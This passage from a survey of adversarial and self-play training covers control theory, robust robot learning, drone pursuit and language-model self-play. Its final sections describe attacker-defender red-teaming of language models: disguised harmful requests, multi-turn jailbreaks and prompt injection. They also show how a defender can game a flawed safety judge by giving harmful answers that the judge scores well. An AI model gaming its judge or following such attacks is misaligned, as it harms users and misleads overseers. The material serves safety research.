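If the penalty coefficient on the disturbance is below 2, the game has no finite value. When the adversary pushes by w, it incurs a penalty of the coefficient times w² and adds at least about pw² to the controller's future loss, so once p exceeds the coefficient, the adversary always gains more from a larger push. With a coefficient of 1.9, the Shapley operator gives successive values of p of 1, 1.68 and 1.94, the last of which exceeds the coefficient. The adversary can therefore make the controller's loss as large as it likes in a game of four steps. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022)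 gives the matrix version of this condition and notes that the adversary may choose arbitrarily large perturbations when the condition fails.

This limit connects the game to H-infinity control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst case. The H-infinity norm of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a disturbance. Here its square is the highest possible ratio of the total x² + u² to the total w², starting from x = 0. The worst disturbance for the controllers in the table is a steady push. Against a push of 1 in every step, the ordinary controller lets the state settle at 1.62, where x² + u² is 1.62² + 1 = 3.62 per step. The equilibrium controller for a price of 4.2 lowers this to 2.78, and the controller u = −x lowers it to 2. No controller can guarantee a ratio below 2, which is also the lowest price at which the game has a value.

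The equilibrium with a penalty of 4.2 on w² gives a guarantee of the same kind. The total of x² + u² is at most 1.75 times the starting x² plus 4.2 times the total w². This holds for any disturbance, including one that depends on the state in a complicated way, so the guarantee can cover the error from approximating a nonlinear system by a linear one.

### Learning the equilibrium with policy gradients

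The calculation above requires a known model. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, studied whether policy-gradient methods can also find the equilibrium. Each player's policy multiplies the state by a number (in general a matrix), which learning adjusts. The total cost is not convex in the controller's number or concave in the adversary's, so in principle gradient steps could stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. Zhang, Yang and Başar proved that, under mild conditions, the two policies form a Nash equilibrium wherever both gradients are zero and the system is stable.

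Their method uses two loops, which also avoids the cycling that simultaneous gradient steps can cause:

1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and train the controller until it reaches a best response.
2. Take one gradient step for the adversary.
3. If the adversary's policy has left a set of permitted policies, move it to the nearest permitted one, then return to step 1.

The disturbance may use only policies that give the controller a credit of less than x² in every step. With a weight of 4.2 on the squared push, this limits pushes to less than about 0.49x, and the equilibrium push of 0.18x is well within that limit. Without the limit, the controller could gain by letting the state grow, because a larger state brings larger pushes and so more credit.

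The method converges from any permitted start at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of outer steps. Near the equilibrium it converges faster, and each step removes a fixed share of the remaining error. This result was the first proof that policy-based methods reach the Nash equilibrium in a class of zero-sum Markov games with continuous states. In simulations, the method often converged without step 3. One version estimates the gradients from sampled data, so the learner doesn't need the model.

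### Training simulated robots against an adversary

A walking robot is too complicated to design a controller for with a Riccati equation. Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya applied the idea of H-infinity control to reinforcement learning in 2005, and Pinto, Davidson and colleagues combined it with neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The 2017 method trains two policies. The controller, called the protagonist in the paper, receives the usual reward for its task. The adversary pushes on chosen parts of the robot's body and receives the negative of that reward. It isn't penalized for pushing, but each push has a maximum size.

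The controller and the adversary take turns training. The controller improves for several updates against a frozen adversary policy, and then the adversary improves against a frozen controller policy. Both use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO.

Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in a physics simulator, training 50 policies for each. The table shows the reward of the best policy from each method when nothing pushes on the robot.

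| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | Training with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer, with three links | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper, with one leg | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d, with two legs | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

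The two methods' best policies performed about equally on three tasks, and adversarial training's best policy was 7–8% ahead on the other two. Adversarial training's average over all 50 runs was better on every task except the pole, which both methods solved.

In their main tests, Pinto and colleagues changed the mass of the robot's torso, or of the pole, and the friction with the ground after training. Training had included pushes but no changes in mass or friction. When friction differed from its training value, the ordinary policies lost much of their reward, and the adversarially trained ones lost less. When both mass and friction changed, adversarial training gave higher rewards for most combinations on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

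Pinto and colleagues also froze the finished controllers and trained a new adversary against each one, which is the exploitability test from earlier sections. The adversarially trained controllers held up better, as expected, since they had trained against the same kind of pushes.

When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary learned to push the pole further in the direction of the lean. When the cart moved fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, because the cart then had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. Pushing backwards would have been less effective, since the controller could have slowed the cart down.

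### Why training by turns can destabilise a system

In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) applied the same scheme to linear-quadratic games, where they could compare the outcome with the exact equilibrium. Even with perfect gradients, alternating training could make a system with a single state variable unstable.

One cause is a poor starting controller. Suppose the price in the drone example is 3 and training starts from the ordinary controller, u = −0.62x, which brings the drone back to its post when there is no disturbance. Under a steady push of 1, the drone's cost is 3.62 per step, but the adversary is charged only 3. The adversary gains 0.62 per step for as long as it keeps pushing, so it has no best response. An adversary that keeps improving pushes harder until its push cancels the controller's correction and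 the drone no longer returns.

Zhang, Hu and Başar showed this with a system whose state grows 2.7-fold in each step without control. A controller that stabilised the system without an adversary no longer did so once the adversary began to learn. They call a controller "robustly stabilizing" if its worst-case amplification of the disturbance is below the level set by the penalty on the disturbance. This condition rules out the failure.

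Even with a good starting controller, the system can become unstable if each player trains too long in its turn. In the same system, the researchers started from a robustly stabilizing controller and let the adversary reach its best response, a push of about 2.56 times the state. They then froze the adversary and trained the controller, which now received a credit of 13.6x² in each step. Because a larger state brought more credit, the controller reduced its cost by correcting less and less, and the system again became unstable. The 2019 method prevents this problem by limiting the adversary's policy, but that limit would not have worked here, because the equilibrium push gives a credit of 1.62x², above the permitted x².

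Their solution has two parts:

- **A better start.** They adjust the initial controller in small steps that lower its H-infinity norm until it is robustly stabilizing. This requires a way to measure the norm, which engineers can estimate from data.
- **Unequal turns.** The adversary trains to a best response, and the controller then takes a single small step. Zhang, Hu and Başar proved that the controller remains robustly stabilizing throughout and converges to the equilibrium at a rate of 1/t.

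This reverses the 2019 loops by making the controller the slow player. In simulations, simpler schedules, such as one step per player, also usually worked when the initial controller was robustly stabilizing, but some schedules with several adversary steps per turn still failed.

These failures depend on penalising pushes without capping their size, whereas the pushes in Pinto and colleagues' tasks were capped. A cap still leaves the problem of choosing how strong the adversary should be. Pinto and colleagues observe that very strong pushes make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from completing the task. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022), learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller in systems that are hard to stabilise, and too strong an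 adversary can make the final policy less robust. The paper therefore looks for ways to keep the system stable during training.

### One adversary or several

Even when training is stable, the controller may learn to resist only the adversary it trained with. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there. When the wind stops, it still leans and may fall.

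An adversary that picks a new wind direction at random at every step doesn't help the robot much, because its gusts cancel out on average. The robot needs to prepare for a strong wind that could come from either side and persist. An adversary can produce that threat only by choosing a direction at random at the start and keeping it, which means randomising over whole policies. The drone example avoids this problem because its equilibrium doesn't involve randomising.

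Vinitsky and colleagues address this by training several adversaries from different random starting points and drawing one for each episode. If the controller adapts too closely to one, another can gain by pushing differently. They tested the method on Hopper, HalfCheetah and the four-legged robot Ant. The adversaries added their own actions to the robot's, at up to a quarter of its strength.

They first checked how specialised the controllers were by pairing each one with adversaries from other training runs, as Lanctot and colleagues did with laser-tag players. Controllers trained with one adversary scored well against that adversary but very badly against those from other runs. Controllers trained with three adversaries did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs.

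The next tests had no adversary but changed the robot's mass and friction. The first number in each cell is the average reward over a range of masses and frictions, and the second is the average over eight harder tests in which friction varied across the body. "Random physics" means the controller trained on masses and frictions drawn at random from the range used for the first number, a common technique called domain randomization.

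| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Random physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,182 / 472 | 1,094 / 913 | 2,039 / 1,598 | 2,021 / 1,565 | 2,662 / 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,659 / 5,592 | 5,593 / 5,664 | 5,912 / 6,046 | 6,323 / 6,406 | 3,864 / 3,656 |
| Ant | 6,336 / 2,908 | 6,349 / 3,206 | 6,432 / 3,272 | 6,438 / 3,203 | 6,743 / 3,613 |

Training against several adversaries clearly beat training against one on Hopper, where it raised the reward by more than 70%. The best gain on HalfCheetah was 13%, and on Ant the difference was at most about 2%. A single adversary helped in some tests, such as the harder ones on Hopper, but made almost no difference on HalfCheetah. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto and colleagues got better results from one adversary because they chose by hand where it could push.

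Random physics did best on Hopper and Ant, partly because its training range matched the first test. It had the same advantage on HalfCheetah but did worst there, because the policy had learned to do well at low friction and neglected the rest of the range. Choosing a better range solved the problem. Adversarial training doesn't require choosing such a range, but an adversary can only imitate changes that its pushes can produce, and these may not include large changes in mass or friction.

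When the total amount of training is fixed, adding adversaries gives each one less practice, and Hopper's results on the harder tests stopped improving beyond three adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues don't know why a population helps. It may approximate a mixed equilibrium, or it may just raise the chance that at least one adversary is strong.

### An opponent who picks the transition probabilities

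The adversary can also be an opponent who chooses how the environment itself behaves. In distributionally robust reinforcement learning, the learner has an estimated model of the transition probabilities, called the nominal model. After each action, the opponent may replace the nominal probabilities with any others within a fixed distance σ, and it picks the ones that are worst for the learner. The value of a state then satisfies

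V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over allowed P of Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ]

This is the Shapley operator for a turn-based game in which the opponent moves second, so the learner does not need to randomise and repeated application converges as before. The model is conservative in letting the opponent choose a different error for every state and action, whereas a robot's real friction is the same wherever it goes.

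Such a policy might seem to need more data than an ordinary one, since it has to work in many environments instead of one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it can need less or more, depending on how one measures the distance between models. They compared two measures:

- **Total variation** is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
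- **Chi-squared divergence** adds up the squared differences in probability, each divided by the nominal probability of that outcome.

With a simulator of the nominal model, ordinary reinforcement learning needs on the order of S·A/((1 − γ)³·ε²) samples for S states, A actions, discount factor γ and accuracy ε. If the uncertainty set is defined by total variation distance with radius σ of at least 1 − γ, robust learning needs (1 − γ)/σ times as many samples, which is a tenth as many at γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1. Under chi-squared divergence with the same γ and σ, it needs between about 11 and 33 times as many as ordinary learning, ignoring constants, according to the improved bounds in Chen and colleagues' 2026 book. At σ = 1, it needs about 100 times as many.

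Total variation helps because the opponent can send the learner to the worst state with probability σ at every step. A good position is worth less because the learner will probably lose it after about 1/σ steps. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1, state values differ by at most about 9, compared with up to 100 in the ordinary problem. Random errors in the estimates do less harm when these differences are smaller.

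Chi-squared divergence does the opposite for rare events. Suppose an action makes a robot fall once in 1,000 tries, and σ = 0.1. The opponent can raise the chance of a fall to 0.101 under total variation, and to about 0.011 under chi-squared divergence. Now suppose the learner's sample contains no falls, so it estimates the chance of a fall as 0. The worst case under total variation becomes 0.1, an error of 0.001. Under chi-squared divergence it becomes 0, because the opponent cannot add probability to an outcome whose estimated probability is 0. That error is about 0.011, eleven times the error in the learner's estimate.

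Total variation requires less data, but it is not the better choice in every application. The two measures describe different opponents, and the learner's accuracy is relative to the worst case under the measure it uses. An engineer who wants protection against events absent from the data needs a measure that lets the opponent introduce them, as total variation does.

### Drones that chase one another

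In pursuit and evasion, the adversary is a real opponent. One player tries to catch the other, and each has to control its own body while reacting to its opponent. Quadrotors (drones with four rotors) have become a test case for whether policies learned in such games work outside a simulator.

*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trained a pursuer and an evader with a method based on PSRO, drawing stored opponents either uniformly or with more weight on difficult ones. Both versions balanced pursuer and evader better than training against only the latest opponent. The researchers then transferred the policies without further training to two real quadrotors, each about 10 centimetres across and 40 grams in weight. In 42 flights, the drones faced both conventional controllers and learned opponents.

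Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, got a different result from a similar comparison. Their drones have a limited field of view, so the players must also keep or break visual contact. The policies run onboard and directly set the total thrust and rate of rotation. They compared plain self-play with the uniform and prioritised forms of fictitious self-play described in the section on StarCraft. With the same amount of data for each role, plain self-play had the best average result for both pursuer and evader. The learned pursuer was also competitive with three conventional guidance methods.

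The two studies used different drones, sensors and opponents, so they don't settle whether a population of past opponents is worth the effort. The StarCraft and Generals.io results also left that question open. Both studies compared policies by their results against groups of learned opponents, and such tests can miss a weakness like KataGo's.

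## Language models that train by playing against themselves

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word. Developers often improve these models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers to problems that people have collected. Training on two-player games does not require collected problems, because the rules determine who won. Several research groups have therefore trained language models by self-play, some to improve general reasoning and others to make the models harder to misuse.

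### A conversation as a Markov game

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, wrote text games as turn-based zero-sum Markov games between two copies of one model. The parts of the definition become:

- **State:** the text in front of the player, with the current position and the earlier moves.
- **Action:** a whole reply, which can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning and ends with a move. Only the move changes the state.
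- **Reward:** zero until the game ends, then 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no discounting.

The model learned tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a poker game with three cards), and a negotiation game in which players trade goods such as wood and gold without knowing what the goods are worth to each other. The state includes the earlier moves because the poker and negotiation games hide information.

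### A separate baseline for each role

SPIRAL is a policy-gradient method. It scales each update by the advantage, which is the game's result minus a baseline that estimates the expected result. Many games favour one role, so SPIRAL keeps a separate baseline for each role in each game. Each baseline is a running average that moves 5% of the way towards each new result.

Suppose the first player wins 80% of games and loses the rest. The baselines settle near 0.6 for the first player and −0.6 for the second. A win then has an advantage of 0.4 for the first player and 1.6 for the second, whose wins are less expected. A single baseline for both roles would not help, because the two players' results always average zero. The separate baselines reduce the average squared advantage from 1 to 0.64.

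Without the baselines, training failed. Within about 200 updates, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters per reply to almost nothing, and it only stated a move. Its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. Noise is the likely cause, because subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The size of the updates also jumped erratically before the collapse.

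### Results on tests outside the games

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions that they had not used in training. They also trained models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores in percent. A "base" model has learned only to continue text, while an "instruct" model has also learned to follow requests.

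| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on every model, but only the base models improved by a large margin. The Llama model and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, so adding the other two games helped little.

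Fixed opponents worked less well than self-play. Performance collapsed when the model trained against random play, and it improved at first but then levelled off when the model trained against either of two existing language models. The learner's win rate against one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% to 62.5%, which Liu, Yu and colleagues interpret as learning to exploit one opponent. The self-play model won 51–52% of games against its own version from 16 updates earlier, so it always had an evenly matched opponent, which helps competition work as a curriculum. However, a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games.

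The evidence on playing strength is limited. The model trained on all three games won 59.5% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged over six games, three of them new to it. An instruct model with no game training won 57.6%. Neither win rate measures exploitability, although tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker are small enough that it can be computed exactly.

### Stratagem: rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

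Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that a reward for winning cannot separate reasoning that is useful elsewhere, such as listing cases and computing expected values, from rules of thumb that work only in one game. They also object that the rules and setting of a game never change, whereas each step in a mathematics problem changes what remains to be solved. Their method replaces SPIRAL's advantage A with

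A · φ + 0.2 · ψ

GPT-4 gives the player's reasoning two scores. The score φ, from 0 to 1, measures how general the reasoning is. The score ψ, from −1 to 1, measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays consistent over the game.

They ran SPIRAL again with its published code for comparison. The first row of the table averages the eight tests from the SPIRAL paper.

| Test | Qwen3-4B-Base | SPIRAL, new run | Stratagem |
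|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tests | 33.1 | 37.5 | 43.3 |
| MATH500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Minerva Math | 24.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.6 | 36.4 | 38.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.9 | 77.4 | 77.9 |

Stratagem was ahead on eight of the nine tests, counting HumanEval. Some margins come from very few questions. The AIME has 30 questions, so the rise from 10% to 20% is three more correct answers. Removing ψ lowered the eight-test average to 40.8, which suggests that both scores help.

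The new run of SPIRAL gained only 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 in the original paper, and Stratagem's score of 43.3 is slightly below the 44.5 reported in that paper. The two groups used different hardware and may have scored the tests differently, so it is hard to tell how much of Stratagem's lead would remain in a comparison with the original result.

When a player loses with an advantage of −1, the formula also oddly gives the full penalty to general reasoning (φ = 1) and none to game-specific reasoning (φ = 0). Only the ψ term can correct this. Because both players can earn ψ, their training signals no longer cancel, so the game is not strictly zero-sum.

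### Contest or extra training?

Any training that teaches a base model to reason at length might raise its test scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful controls for this in *GameSmith*. They had a language model write 26 new games, then expanded these and SPIRAL's three into 336 variants. Their models first imitated a larger model and then trained by self-play. The table gives Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 tests, and each kind of imitation used the same amount of text.

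| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating game moves, with the reasoning removed | 28.8 |
| Imitating solutions to problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Imitating play in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| The same, then self-play with SPIRAL's method | 62.5 |
| Imitating play in the larger collection | 62.5 |
| The same, then self-play with SPIRAL's method | 62.7 |
| The same, then self-play with a new baseline | 64.9 |

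Imitation produced 17 of the 19.4 points gained in the last row. Most of that gain did not depend on games, since imitating solutions to ordinary problems worked about as well as imitating play in SPIRAL's three games. The written reasoning was essential. In the last row's version, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points to each of the four models tested.

The new baseline deals with a problem of scale. With hundreds of variants, the model meets each one only a few times, so SPIRAL's running averages are unreliable. Li, Zhang and colleagues combine the average result m₁ of the other games of the same kind in the current batch with a prediction m₂ from the game's rules and size:

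baseline = (K · m₁ + κ · m₂) / (K + κ)

K is the number of those other games, and κ sets the weight of the prediction. Each variant is played five times, so K is at least 4, and κ is 4. If the other four games average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3.

These controls do not rule out a benefit from competition. In the SPIRAL experiments, self-play starting from an untrained base model beat imitation of a stronger model. But neither set of controls includes the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary problems with checkable answers, so they cannot separate the effect of competition from that of extra training.

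### An attacker and a defender

Self-play for safety uses a different game. One player writes requests meant to draw out a harmful answer, and the other tries to answer safely. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both roles in a method called Self-RedTeam. A round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. It disguises a harmful request as innocent and makes a harmless one look suspicious.
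2. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
3. A third model, the judge, decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. The defender earns points for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. It loses points for the opposite, and the attacker receives the negative of the defender's score.

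Both players also earn a small reward for using the right format, and the attacker earns another for keeping the original intent of the request. Liu, Jiang and colleagues treat these extra rewards as constraints on the strategies, not as part of the zero-sum game.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

The theorem concerns a simplified game in which the judge scores an unsafe answer −1 and a safe answer at least 0. A plain refusal must count as safe, and it scores 0 because it is unhelpful. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible request safely.

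The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe answer to some request at equilibrium. The attacker could send that request every time, so the defender's equilibrium score could be no higher than −1. But a defender who always refused would score at least 0, so the defender would gain by always refusing, and the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium.

The theorem does not guarantee that the defender is useful. If refusing is the best possible reply to some request, then an attacker who sends only that request and a defender who refuses everything are in equilibrium. This is why the training game includes harmless requests.

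Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that the guarantee holds only on average when the defender's answers vary. Suppose the game's value is 0 and the attacker never sends a certain request. If the attacker did send it, the defender would give a harmful answer scoring −1 one time in ten, and otherwise a helpful answer scoring 0.5. The average is 0.35, so the attacker has no reason to send the request, and the two strategies are still an equilibrium. Wen and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best answer to every request, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer the defender might give then scores at least 0. Training gives no direct practice on requests that the attacker never sends, so neither theorem shows that a trained model is safe.

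### Measured results

Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained five models and tested them on requests from outside the training game. Each table cell gives the percentages before and after training. The last column covers X-Teaming, an automated attack that adapts over several turns of conversation.

| Model | Harmful answers to disguised harmful requests | Answers to harmless requests that look harmful | Successful X-Teaming attacks |
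|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87 → 54 | 99 → 97 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86 → 49 | 99 → 98 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74 → 37 | 99 → 97 | 76 → 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 → 21 | 98 → 94 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed | 99 → 24 | 99 → 81 | – |

The improvement is large, and the models rarely became over-cautious, except for the one that started without safety training. But the X-Teaming results, the closest thing here to an exploitability test, show that the trained models were still far from the safe equilibrium.

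This study isolates the effect of competition better than the reasoning studies do. Before training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 74% of the disguised requests. Training it as a defender against a fixed set of attacks reduced this to 51%, while training it through self-play instead reduced it to 37%. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore accounts for about 60% of the improvement, and the changing opponent for the rest. Self-play also made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play.

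Wen and colleagues train a separate model for each role, alternating between them, because the two goals push shared parameters in opposite directions. Liu, Jiang and colleagues keep a single model but scale the advantages separately for each role. They found this scaling critical, much as SPIRAL needed separate baselines.

The attacker may also be too weak at the start. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks, so they first trained it on examples. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains the attacker first, to keep the defender from dominating.

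*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contest that OpenAI ran at a much larger scale. It trained an attacker on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders that trained against a learning attacker became more robust than defenders facing a frozen one, and did so faster. Later attackers were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so there was little sign of cycling. But with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tactics, so the full system used many defenders, as AlphaStar's league used many opponents. The game was only roughly zero-sum because the defender also had to finish its original task, which often made the rewards asymmetric.

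OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked that model in scenarios held out from training, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. On other held-out tests, which included the strongest attacks, the model resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks.

### When the judge is wrong

In all of these safety games, "safe" means that the judge gives a good score, so the theorem still holds when the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a helpful one.

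If the judge's scores are never wrong by more than δ, a defender that is optimal under the judge has a true exploitability of at most 2δ. Its guaranteed payoff is at most δ below the judge's value of the game, and the true value is at most δ above it. But δ is the largest error, not the average one, so a judge can be right 99% of the time and still leave the defender with no meaningful guarantee. For example, if the judge gives 0.5 to a single harmful answer that deserves −1, then δ is at least 1.5 and the bound is at least 3, although exploitability in this game cannot exceed 2.

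Training can also hide this kind of mistake. Suppose the judge gives 0.5 to one type of harmful answer and 0 to a refusal. The best defender then gives the harmful answer every time. The attacker is rewarded for low scores, so it stops sending requests that lead to that answer, and neither player receives a signal that something is wrong. A malicious user wants the harmful answer and so has reason to send those requests. Similarly, KataGo's error about ring-shaped groups survived self-play because both sides shared it.

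If the judge marks harmless answers as failures, the attacker can win by provoking them, and the defender learns to avoid acceptable answers. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases in which the automatic grader would fail a reasonable answer. Their main system uses both programs and language models to check whether attacks follow its rules, and gives no reward for those that don't. This removes invalid attacks but does not correct the grader's mistakes about valid ones.

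Liu, Jiang and colleagues checked whether their gains depended on one judge. They trained a model with Qwen3Guard as the judge instead of WildGuard, then scored it with WildGuard. It did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the model trained with WildGuard. Separate judges scored the adaptive attacks, and the trained models resisted those better too. These tests are good evidence that the models did not simply learn one judge's quirks, but they would miss failures that all the judges overlook. Finding those would take people who read the answers, or an attacker whose reward does not come from such a judge.
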